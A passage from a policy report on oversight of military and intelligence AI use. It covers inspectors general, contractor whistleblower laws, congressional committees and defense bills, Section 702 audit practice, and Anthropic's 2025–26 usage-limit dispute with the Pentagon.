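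The inspector general's inquiry into Hegseth is strong evidence that the office can still reach a finding against the head of the department. Because the inquiry concerned operational plans, Hegseth could arguably have tried to stop it, but he would then have had to explain himself to the committee whose leaders had requested it. A developer's complaint about a classified program would not usually have the backing of committee leaders.

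The case also shows how much an inspector general depends on records. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. Some of the messages had been set to delete automatically, so the investigators relied partly on the copy that The Atlantic had published. If prompts on an air-gapped network were deleted, there would probably be no copy outside the government.

The office has continued to take up sensitive subjects. According to DoW OIG (2026), it opened an evaluation of troop deployments inside the United States in May 2026, again at the request of senators. The senators had sent their request more than six months earlier.

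Trump nominated Platte Moring, a lawyer, to succeed Storch. Christopher Fox, who signed IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) as the intelligence community's inspector general, had advised Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, before he was appointed to oversee her office. An outside auditor would regard that as a reason to check Fox's work more closely, though not as proof of bias. The NSA inspector general's office, which an acting official was running at the time, reported no attempts by the agency to interfere with its work in the six months to March 2025.

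### How a developer or its employees can complain

A developer can file a complaint itself. The intelligence community's inspector general may accept one from "any person", and the Pentagon runs a hotline open to the public. Having something specific to report is harder. NGA's inspector general received 4,089 contacts in the six months to March 2026, and only 143 (about 3%) led to actionable complaints or referrals. A company that had only read about a possible misuse in the news would probably not have enough detail for an inspector general to act on.

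An employee with a security clearance who works alongside the users is much more likely to have evidence. Two laws protect such people from retaliation:

- 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers employees of defense contractors and subcontractors. They may report a violation of law related to a contract, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public. They can make the report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, GAO or certain other officials. If the department does not put right a reprisal, the employee can sue the employer in federal court.
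- 50 U.S.C. 3234 covers contractors' employees in the intelligence community, for similar subjects and a shorter list of recipients. The law leaves enforcement to the president and does not offer the same route to court.

The defense law excludes disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies. NSA and NGA belong to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so an engineer who works on their systems would generally have to rely on the weaker law. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) also allows contractors to intelligence agencies to report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general if they intend to take it to Congress.

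Both laws protect people's jobs but not a company's contract. This may discourage complaints even at a developer that wants its limits enforced. Its engineers might worry that a complaint would annoy the customer, and its managers might fear losing business under the 2026 memorandum's "pattern of conduct" rule.

Secrecy also limits what the company learns. An engineer who saw a forbidden use of the model could lawfully describe it to an inspector general with the right clearance, but usually not to a company manager without one. If the company then punished the engineer, 10 U.S.C. 4701 would entitle it to a copy of the inspector general's findings about the punishment, but it would have no right to the findings about how the agency had used the model.

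## Congress and its intelligence committees

Unlike an inspector general, Congress can change the law and refuse to fund a program. Its committees can also call a defense secretary to testify in public. But most of what they know about a classified program comes from the agency that runs it.

### What agencies must tell the committees

*50 U.S.C. § 3091* (2021) requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant activities that an agency plans but has not begun. An activity can start without the committees' approval under the same section. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly, a duty that already appeared in *50 USC 413*, the section's older number.

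Congress chose to limit how many people are told about covert operations. A 1974 law had the CIA report its covert operations to as many as eight committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, Congress cut the number to two in 1980, and those committees were supposed to get prior notice and full access in return. Since 1991 the president has been responsible for keeping both committees informed.

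Agency heads have their own duty to inform the committees, with an exception. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* (2014) lets them limit what they report out of "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". A committee can challenge an agency that overuses this exception only if the committee suspects that something is missing.

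The rules are tighter for covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. The president has to approve each one in writing and normally tells both committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight members: the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. These members can't discuss what they hear with their colleagues, and usually have little or no staff help in judging it.

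Suppose an intelligence agency starts using a language model to profile Americans from location data it bought lawfully. The committees should hear about the program if it is significant. But if they already know that the agency buys the data, officials might treat the model as a technical detail and not report it. Breaking the developer's usage limit would not make the program illegal, so the duty to report illegal activity would not apply.

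### Money, staff and divided responsibility

Intelligence agencies may spend money on an activity only if Congress has authorized it, and the appropriations committees then decide how much to provide. The Senate's draft spending bill for 2027, summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, would give the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies nearly $1.1 trillion. Congress can forbid agencies to spend any of this money on a program it dislikes.

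This power works best on expensive things, such as satellites. Even the full $200 million that the Pentagon could pay one developer under its 2025 agreements is about 0.02% of the Senate's total. Once an agency has a model, using it for a forbidden purpose may cost almost nothing extra, so a committee would not notice that use from the budget.

Each intelligence committee has a few dozen security-cleared staff to oversee eighteen agencies and offices. These staff can't share classified details with an outside AI expert who lacks the right clearance.

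The armed services committees oversee most military operations instead. The intelligence committees mainly oversee an analyst's use of a model to summarize intercepted calls, while the armed services committees mainly oversee a military command's use of the same model to rank targets. A separate law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 48 hours of certain lethal and capture operations outside active war zones. That notice covers the operation and might never mention the software used in it. Some members can connect the two kinds of work, including Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on both the Senate intelligence and armed services committees.

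### The Senate study of CIA interrogation

The Senate intelligence committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation is the best-documented case of a committee investigating an agency that resisted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and used waterboarding and other coercive methods on some of them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | President Bush authorizes the CIA to capture and detain suspects |
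| August 2002 | The CIA begins using the coercive methods |
| September 2002 | The CIA briefs the committee's chair and vice chair on them |
| September 2006 | The CIA briefs the full committee |
| January 2009 | President Obama ends the program |
| March 2009 | The committee votes 14–1 to begin the study |
| December 2012 | The committee approves the study, 9–6 |
| December 2014 | The committee publishes a summary |

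For four years, restricted briefings kept the CIA's interrogation program from nearly all of the senators responsible for overseeing it. The full Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the methods on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 detainees identified in the committee's study had entered CIA custody.

A news report prompted the Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of CIA interrogations. In December 2007 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, and the committee sent staff to read the cables describing the same sessions. Their findings persuaded the committee to open a full study. The staff eventually went through more than six million pages of CIA material and wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages, of which the committee published about 500.

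The study concluded that the CIA had given Congress much inaccurate information. The agency told the committee it had held fewer than 100 people, but the study counted at least 119. The staff also checked the 20 successes the CIA had cited most often to justify its methods, and found the agency's account of each one wrong in some fundamental respect. An appendix compares the CIA director's 2007 testimony to the committee with the agency's own records and lists many errors.

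In its June 2013 reply, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared, had managed the program badly at first and had sometimes described it inaccurately. But it denied systematically misleading Congress and maintained that the detainees had provided intelligence that helped stop attacks. It took no position on whether it could have obtained the same information without coercion. Most of the committee's Republicans also rejected the main conclusions. They objected that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. The committee's majority attributed this to a criminal investigation under way at the time.

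The two sides also fought over documents. The CIA had the Senate staff work in a building it leased in Virginia, on a computer network it set up for them. According to Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, CIA personnel removed about 900 documents from the staff's side of the network in 2010. The White House withheld about 9,400 more while it considered whether they were privileged.

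In January 2014 the CIA searched the committee staff's side of the network to find out how they had obtained an internal agency review, which it suspected they had got improperly. The agency's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and the CIA director apologized. A CIA review board later recommended no discipline.

The committee prevailed in the end. It read millions of an agency's secret records and published conclusions that the agency disputed, which no developer could have done. In 2015 Congress also used the annual defense bill to restrict interrogators in every agency to the methods in the Army's field manual, so that a later president could not bring back the coercive methods just by issuing an order.

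The Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its study of CIA interrogation more than twelve years after the agency first used the methods it examined, and the program had ended before the committee voted to study it. On that schedule, a developer whose model an agency misused in 2026 would read about it in 2038. The investigators also relied on detailed cables, and a committee investigating the misuse of AI would have no equivalent if the agency did not keep its analysts' prompts.

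### What recent defense acts require on AI

The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the Defense Department, and it usually passes. Congress generally attaches the intelligence committees' annual bill to it, and used this route to order the section 6721 reviews by inspectors general. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026), from the think tank LawAI, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. Many of them are meant to speed up adoption. President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025 (AI Law Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). The table lists the main duties to inform Congress, including two from earlier years.

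| Fiscal year | What the department must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brief the defense committees on any change to Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of the change |
| 2025 | Report on lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed | Yearly, through 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Notify the committees when it waives the directive | Within 30 days of the waiver |
| 2026, section 1513 | Give an update on security standards for AI contractors | June 16, 2026 |
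| 2026, section 1533 | Build a standard way to assess AI models, then assess its major systems | June 2027 and January 2028 |
| 2026, section 1535 | Report on its policy for the most advanced AI | January 31, 2027 |

The committees get the most detail about autonomous weapons. A waiver notice under section 1061 must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its duration. The notice must be unclassified, although the department can add a classified annex. If the committees or the department released the notice, a developer might learn that a weapon had skipped the normal review, but it would not learn whether the weapon used its model.

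Section 1533 applies to AI models in general, and its assessments must cover compliance with the department's ethical principles. But the department only has to assess systems with at least 500 users a year, and it can leave out those still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, with the most serious uses, might have very few users. The department would not have to assess a secret program in which 40 analysts use AI to profile Americans.

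According to DefenseScoop (2025), a committee of senior officials must assess how people could override AI, among other things, for a report due in January 2027. The law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. It was supposed to exist by April 1, 2026, but there was no public sign of it by the end of June. In March, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the department's plans for the committee, with an emphasis on competition with China.

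Democratic Senator Peter Welch drafted a more direct approach. His *AI Risk Ledger NDAA Amendment* (2024) would have required the Pentagon to keep a searchable database of every use of the AI systems covered by the amendment and to assess the risks of each deployment. An inspector general or committee could have searched this ledger for uses that a developer had forbidden. The Pentagon's inventory is incomplete and falls far short of such a ledger.

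### What the committees did in 2026

Three advocacy groups asked the committees to intervene while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over usage limits. According to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*, the groups wanted testimony from Hegseth and other officials, documents on surveillance and autonomous weapons from the Pentagon and four AI developers, and regular reports to Congress on AI in classified systems.

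Congress first responded mostly with statements. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said he was "deeply disturbed" and called for binding rules. A House Armed Services Committee staff member told Axios that the committee was tracking the dispute but had not weighed in. The committees may also have held closed briefings that the public does not know about.

By March 11, Senate Democrats were drafting legislation to limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill six days later and said "Congress is behind". She also questioned Trump's nominees about AI at an Armed Services hearing.

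On June 5, the White House issued NSPM-11, which ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego responded to that order with a letter to Hegseth. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on AI policy the same month, but The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that her request went to the Banking Committee and concerned model reviews and chip exports.

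The armed services committees were already writing the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, and the bill became their main response. Madeline Field sees both chambers' versions as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy (*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, War on the Rocks, 2026).

### Bills that would put limits into law

| Bill | Main limits on the Defense Department | Last known step in 2026 |
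|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Killing by autonomous weapons, spying on Americans, nuclear launch | Introduced March 17 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Offensive fully autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance, nuclear targeting and launch | Introduced June 2 |
| S. 4682 (Kelly) | Use of force without human judgment | Sent to committee June 4 |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Autonomous weapons and surveillance | Introduced in June |
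| Coons–Reed bill | Nuclear launch, some surveillance without a warrant, lethal force without human judgment | Sent to committee June 8 |
| Senate defense bill, S. 4784 | Based largely on the Coons–Reed bill | Committee approved it June 10; stalled on the floor |
| House defense bill, H.R. 8800 | Tells the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 | House passed it July 22 |

The separate bills matter mainly as sources of text for the defense bill. Gillibrand's had no co-sponsors when it came out, and her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted most of Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill, and large parts of Mark Kelly's, into the defense bill's starting text, Arms Control Today reports. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw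 Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that a controversial provision would not have made it into that text.

The Senate version would write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, which would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Those records would give reviewers some of the information they most lack. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

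The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The database would help people find unreliable systems but, like NSPM-11's provisions on AI incidents, would not cover deliberate misuse of a working model.

The reach of a surveillance ban would depend heavily on its wording. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the Senate draft as a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The summary of what appears to be the original Coons–Reed bill, in BillTrack50 (2026), mentions only certain kinds of warrantless surveillance. If buying and analyzing data counted as surveillance, even the narrower ban could stop the Pentagon from profiling a whole city, because agencies generally buy location data without a warrant. Arms Control Today finds the committee's text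 less specific about surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

The limits on weapons are looser than they sound. Slotkin's office says the AI Guardrails Act would ban autonomous weapons from killing "without human authorization" (Office of Senator Slotkin (2026)). But Responsible Statecraft quotes the bill as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", close to the undefined phrase in Directive 3000.09. The Senate committee's text uses the same phrase about judgment. A lawyer could read that phrase as allowing a drone to choose its own targets once a commander has decided to launch it.

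Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) has a broader definition, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. The "or" could bring in weapons that find targets but leave the attack to a person. The House committee would have the Pentagon revise its directive to cover mission planning as well, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could matter more to developers of language models, since planning and drawing up target lists are closer to what their models do. The House version otherwise leaves more to the Pentagon.

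BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon said in the contract dispute that its guidelines already forbid mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill. If so, a law with the same content would restrict the Pentagon little further, except that it could no longer change those rules without asking Congress. That is a real disadvantage in a war, but it is also the main reason to want a law.

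None of these limits was in force by mid-November. The Senate voted 50 to 46 on July 14 to take up its defense bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its version 216 to 212 and attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The AI provisions had support from both parties in the Senate committee, but they could fail because of a dispute over something else. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include firm limits. On November 17, a former Republican congressman was still discussing what to leave out of the bill, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026). The previous year's act became law in mid-December, so this is not unusually late.

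### What a law would change for developers

A statute would narrow the gap between what the law allows and what developers permit. Suppose Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI to profile people in the United States without a warrant. A developer that had accepted "any lawful use" would get that limit without negotiating for it, because the forbidden use would no longer be lawful. If a developer had its own ban on mass surveillance, military lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees would now be checking compliance with a very similar rule.

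Making a developer's limit law could greatly increase the chance that someone corrects a breach. In the earlier illustration, that chance was about 5% when reviewers considered the limit in one case in ten. If the limit became law and they considered it in eight cases out of ten, the chance would rise to about 41%, even if records, independence and enforcement did not improve.

A statutory ban would bring other protections. The president would have to promptly report a forbidden intelligence program to the committees as an illegal activity. A contractor's employee who complained would be reporting a violation of law, and would not need to argue that a broken contract term was mismanagement. Every supplier would face the same rule, so an agency could not avoid it by switching to a less demanding supplier.

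A law would still leave gaps. The 2027 proposals cover the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, but not the CIA, the FBI or DHS. Government lawyers would interpret the law first, often in secret. A weak law might even hurt a developer that sets a stricter limit, because the department could say that Congress had considered the question and chosen a looser rule. A duty to report violations to the committees would also not require the government to tell the developer.

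### Reports to Congress that AI drafts

Pentagon officials now use AI to write some of the reports that Congress requires. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary, described loading the relevant papers into a model and having it draft a yearly report, which took five hours of work instead of 200. Another official, Jacob Glassman, had a short-staffed team use GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, to write a report he did not identify. About a week later, the team told him it was their best in five years.

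The time savings could be very large. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. At 200 hours each, they would take 280,000 hours a year, or about 135 people working full time. At five hours each, they would take fewer than four people. Most reports probably don't take 200 hours, but Congress could get more of them on time and staff could spend longer on the difficult ones.

The committees should be concerned about what is lost with the other 195 hours of work. Cutting the time spent on formatting and rewriting is no loss, but some of the hours presumably go into calling program offices, finding figures that disagree and asking why. A model that works only from the papers it receives can't discover that an office left something out. It may turn a patchy set of documents into a polished, unqualified report, and a tired official with five hours to spend on it might not notice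 the gaps.

This matters especially for AI oversight because most of what Congress has enacted on military AI so far requires reports, briefings and notices. Suppose the department used a model to draft its yearly report on autonomous weapons, and the draft omitted one program. Everything in the draft could be accurate, and the committee would have no reason to ask about the missing program.

Committee staff can check an agency's account by asking for the source documents and comparing them with other records. The Senate staff who studied CIA interrogation found errors in the director's testimony by reading the underlying cables, but they needed years and had to fight for access. Committee staff can also use AI to compare thousands of pages quickly, provided the agency hands them over.

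## Compliance checks on Section 702 surveillance

The Justice Department has for years counted the FBI's mistakes in using a classified database of messages that the government collects under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Much of that count is public. No public record of AI use on classified networks is nearly as detailed.

### What the FBI searches

Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a warrant for each person. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of targets a year. Officials may not target Americans, but the government also gets messages that Americans send to targets. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own national security investigations, about 3% of the total.

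A query is a search of the stored messages for a term such as a name or phone number. If the term is likely to identify an American, the search is a "U.S. person query" and stricter rules apply. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid returning much else. If an agent found a Chicago phone number on a phone captured from a terrorist group, searching for that number would probably meet these requirements, but searching for every number on the same street would not.

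### The layers of checking

The DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes a system that Congress tightened in 2024. (DOJ OIG is the Justice Department's inspector general.) A search for an American now goes through these steps:

1. The agent labels the search as a U.S. person query, writes down the facts that justify it and gets an FBI lawyer's approval. Searches for politicians or journalists also need approval from the FBI's deputy director.
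2. The FBI's software logs the term, the date, the agent and the written reason.
3. FBI internal auditors review the search, usually within about a week.
4. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is independent of the FBI, review it separately. They also sample searches that agents labeled as foreign.
5. The division reports every breach it finds to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and to Congress. It also assesses the program twice a year with the Director of National Intelligence's office.
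6. The court examines the FBI's rules and compliance record each year, and can refuse to approve the rules.

Inspectors general review the program from time to time. So does the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that checks whether counterterrorism programs protect people's rights.

These layers of review are less independent than they look, because most of them start from the FBI's own logs. The Justice Department's lawyers have no direct access to the FBI's search systems. The inspector general relied on those lawyers' rulings and did not recheck individual searches.

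### The improper searches

Reviewers found few problems in the program's first years, but from about 2016 they found a growing number of improper searches. Many FBI agents misunderstood the test for when a search was allowed. Their software also searched Section 702 data by default, so some agents searched it without knowing. A "batch" tool let agents run thousands of terms under a single justification, so one bad decision could lead to thousands of improper searches.

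In October 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches. The court also objected that FBI agents, unlike staff at the other agencies with access, did not have to write down why they were searching for an American. The FBI began requiring written reasons in 2019, but agents could pick one from a menu.

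The violations continued in 2020 and 2021, when reviewers found improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches in 2021. In most of these, agents had failed to mark the person they searched for as an American.

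One problem was that the FBI and the Justice Department interpreted the same written test differently. EPIC (2022) describes an inspector general's finding that this disagreement and poor communication had delayed reports of violations to the court. In 2021 the court called the FBI's interpretation "unreasonably lenient".

The more effective reforms began that summer. The FBI changed its software to leave out Section 702 data unless an agent chose to include it, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. It later required agents to explain their searches in their own words. In 2023 the FBI introduced penalties for repeated carelessness, and the 2024 law required prior approval and a Justice Department audit for every search labeled as a U.S. person query. Reforms that worked came about five years after the first signs of trouble, with a court and a team of full-time reviewers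 pressing for them.

### What the compliance rates measure

| Searches reviewed | Reviewer | Number | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, April 2020–March 2021 | FBI auditors | 2,159 | 82% met the search test |
| Sample, July 2021–March 2022 | FBI auditors | 558 | 96% met the search test |
| All labeled as U.S. person queries, April 2024–April 2025 | Justice Department | About 9,089 | 98.6% met every rule; 99.3% met the search test |
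| FBI-wide sample labeled as foreign, May–June 2024 | Justice Department | 498 | 99.2% met every rule |
| Searches labeled as foreign at 18 field offices and one headquarters division, April 2024–January 2025 | Justice Department | 10,667 | 98.6% met every rule |

The first two rows include searches of data from other kinds of foreign intelligence surveillance, so they are not directly comparable with the rest, but the improvement is still large. Of the 9,089 searches for Americans, 127 broke a rule, and 68 of those failed the search test. Typing errors accounted for 37 of the 68, and the agent lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18.

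A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), reports a 98.9% compliance rate for searches labeled as U.S. person queries. It also states that FBI staff involved in a violation immediately lose access to the raw data. But the Justice Department's inspector general found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it for mistakes such as typing errors.

The 98.6% rate for Americans covers only searches that agents labeled correctly. In the two samples of searches labeled as foreign, reviewers found 66 that were about Americans, or roughly 0.6%. If the FBI ran 100,000 such searches, that rate would put about 600 searches for Americans outside the full audit.

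The rates also measure compliance with the law, which does not require a warrant for these searches. If a developer's own limit required a warrant, all 9,089 searches could have violated it.

FBI agents also search Section 702 data for Americans much less than they used to. The FBI counted almost 3 million U.S. person queries in the year to November 2021, though one cyber investigation accounted for much of them. It counted 5,518 in the year to November 2024. The number rose to 7,413 the following year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

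Some FBI and Justice Department officials worry that agents now skip useful searches because they dread the paperwork and audits. None of the agents the inspector general interviewed said they did this, and nobody has studied why searches declined. But a developer that asked an agency for equally close checks on its model could expect the same objection.

### A search that nobody logged

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers visiting an FBI field office noticed a filter that narrowed search results to particular people's messages. The FBI had treated the filter as a way to sort results. In February 2025, the lawyers concluded that each use was a new search, which needed its own record and, if the messages were an American's, its own approval.

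FBI agents had used the filter since 2014, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Nobody can now count how often they used it. The board's staff thought the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filter nearly always showed messages the first search had already found. The FBI switched the filter off, then brought it back with logging.

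For more than a decade, the most closely audited search system in the government had a gap in its logs, which the lawyers found by watching agents work. Cleared developer staff on site might notice a similar gap in an AI model's records, but a developer that received only the logs probably would not.

### The phone records that overseers approved

Close checks on individual searches did not settle whether an earlier surveillance program was itself legal. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. In May 2006 the surveillance court approved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and it then renewed its approval about every 90 days. Justice Department lawyers defended the program,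 and the intelligence committees knew about it.

The overseers caught violations of the program's rules. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. The court temporarily made the NSA seek its approval for searches but let the collection continue.

The public learned of the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. The court did not write a full opinion explaining why the program was legal until that August, seven years after first approving it. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the statute did not authorize the program. A federal appeals court in New York reached the same conclusion in May 2015, and Congress ended the bulk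 collection that year.

The surveillance court usually heard only the government's side, so no one was there to argue against reading "relevant" to mean everyone's records. Since 2024 the court has generally had to appoint an outside expert when it reviews the Section 702 rules. In 2025 these experts' concerns led the government to restrict how the NSA shares Americans' information when it vets foreign travelers.

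The phone companies at least knew they were handing over the records, although secrecy orders kept them from saying so. A developer whose model runs on an air-gapped network might not know that a given program was using it.

### Weaker overseers and an expired law

In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left only Beth Williams and no quorum, so the board's 2026 review of Section 702 is a staff report it did not vote on. The review has valuable new data showing that FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. But a full board could also vote on recommendations. In 2023 it voted three to two to recommend that a judge approve searches for information about Americans, and Williams was one of the two who disagreed.

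The FBI's internal audit office has also lost standing. Attorney General William Barr authorized it in 2020 as a separate office under an assistant director. In March 2025 the FBI told staff that the office would join the Inspection Division and lose its assistant director post, and the office's head resigned the next month. The national security audit unit then had three FBI employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen vacancies. The board's staff reported that the unit's work and staffing had not changed since the move.

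In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had carried out all the search reforms in the 2024 law, but would not conclude from one good year that the problems were over. Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, declined the office's request for an interview. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department keep reviewing every search labeled as a U.S. person query. The legal requirement to do so was due to end by April 20, 2026, and it is unclear whether the full reviews have continued.

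Section 702 was also due to expire that day. CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reports that Congress first extended it to April 30. A second act of the U.S. Congress (2026) moved the date to June 12, and then the law lapsed. Collection continued because the statute allows it until the court's latest yearly approval runs out. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible.

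By November some Democrats and Republicans wanted to revive the law before the new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner among its supporters. Privacy advocates objected that the incoming Congress would be more likely to demand reforms. The law's expiry dates have given Congress leverage to add new search rules, which it did when it renewed the law in 2018 and 2024.

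### Which of these conditions exist for AI models

Reviewers could count the FBI's improper searches because the FBI logged its searches. No public rule requires agencies to keep a similar log of AI prompts on classified networks. Without a log, reviewers often depend on people to report themselves. GAO (2026) found that the FBI relies on self-reporting to learn when staff break its rules on assessments, a preliminary kind of inquiry. The FBI thinks self-reporting probably misses violations.

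The Section 702 log would cover only part of what an AI model does. If an FBI agent had a model search the database for an American's emails, that would probably count as a query. Having the model then turn the results into a profile of that person might not count as one, because the FBI's definition covers retrieving messages, not analyzing them. The rules would not cover location data that an agency bought from a broker.

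Contracts and Directive 3000.09 set written standards for some AI uses. But the FBI and the Justice Department disagreed for years about a three-part test, even though a court could interpret it. Phrases like "mass surveillance" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" would leave at least as much room for disagreement, and no court regularly reviews how agencies apply them to AI.

Oversight of national security AI also lacks the public reporting that Section 702 surveillance receives. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence releases yearly counts of searches for Americans and redacted versions of the court's opinions, though often late. It published the court's March 2025 opinion that September. There is no comparable public count of AI uses that broke a rule.

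Even under Section 702, violation reports go to the court and Congress rather than to the companies that supply the messages, so a company would normally learn of misuse when the public does. A developer would have to negotiate for earlier notice in its contract.

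## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits

In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop every usage limit on Claude. Anthropic dropped all but two. By March 2026 the department had labeled the company a risk to national security, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

### From the 2025 contract to the February deadline

The department started using Claude Gov in March 2025, under terms that already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its officials did not treat those terms as dangerous at the time. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while the terms were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

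The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI. Officials wanted Claude on it, but only if Anthropic let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that the department was pressing four AI companies to accept this standard. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic's two remaining limits had considerable gray areas, and that negotiating over individual uses was unworkable.

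Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary, traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March. In January Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

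According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Michael later described this as a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander who has to call a company during an operation is in practice asking its permission. This was probably the weakest part of Anthropic's position.

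Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier it fears might sabotage its systems. Alternatively, the department might treat Claude as essential rather than dangerous, and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

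Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that the technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably, and that others could undermine democratic values.

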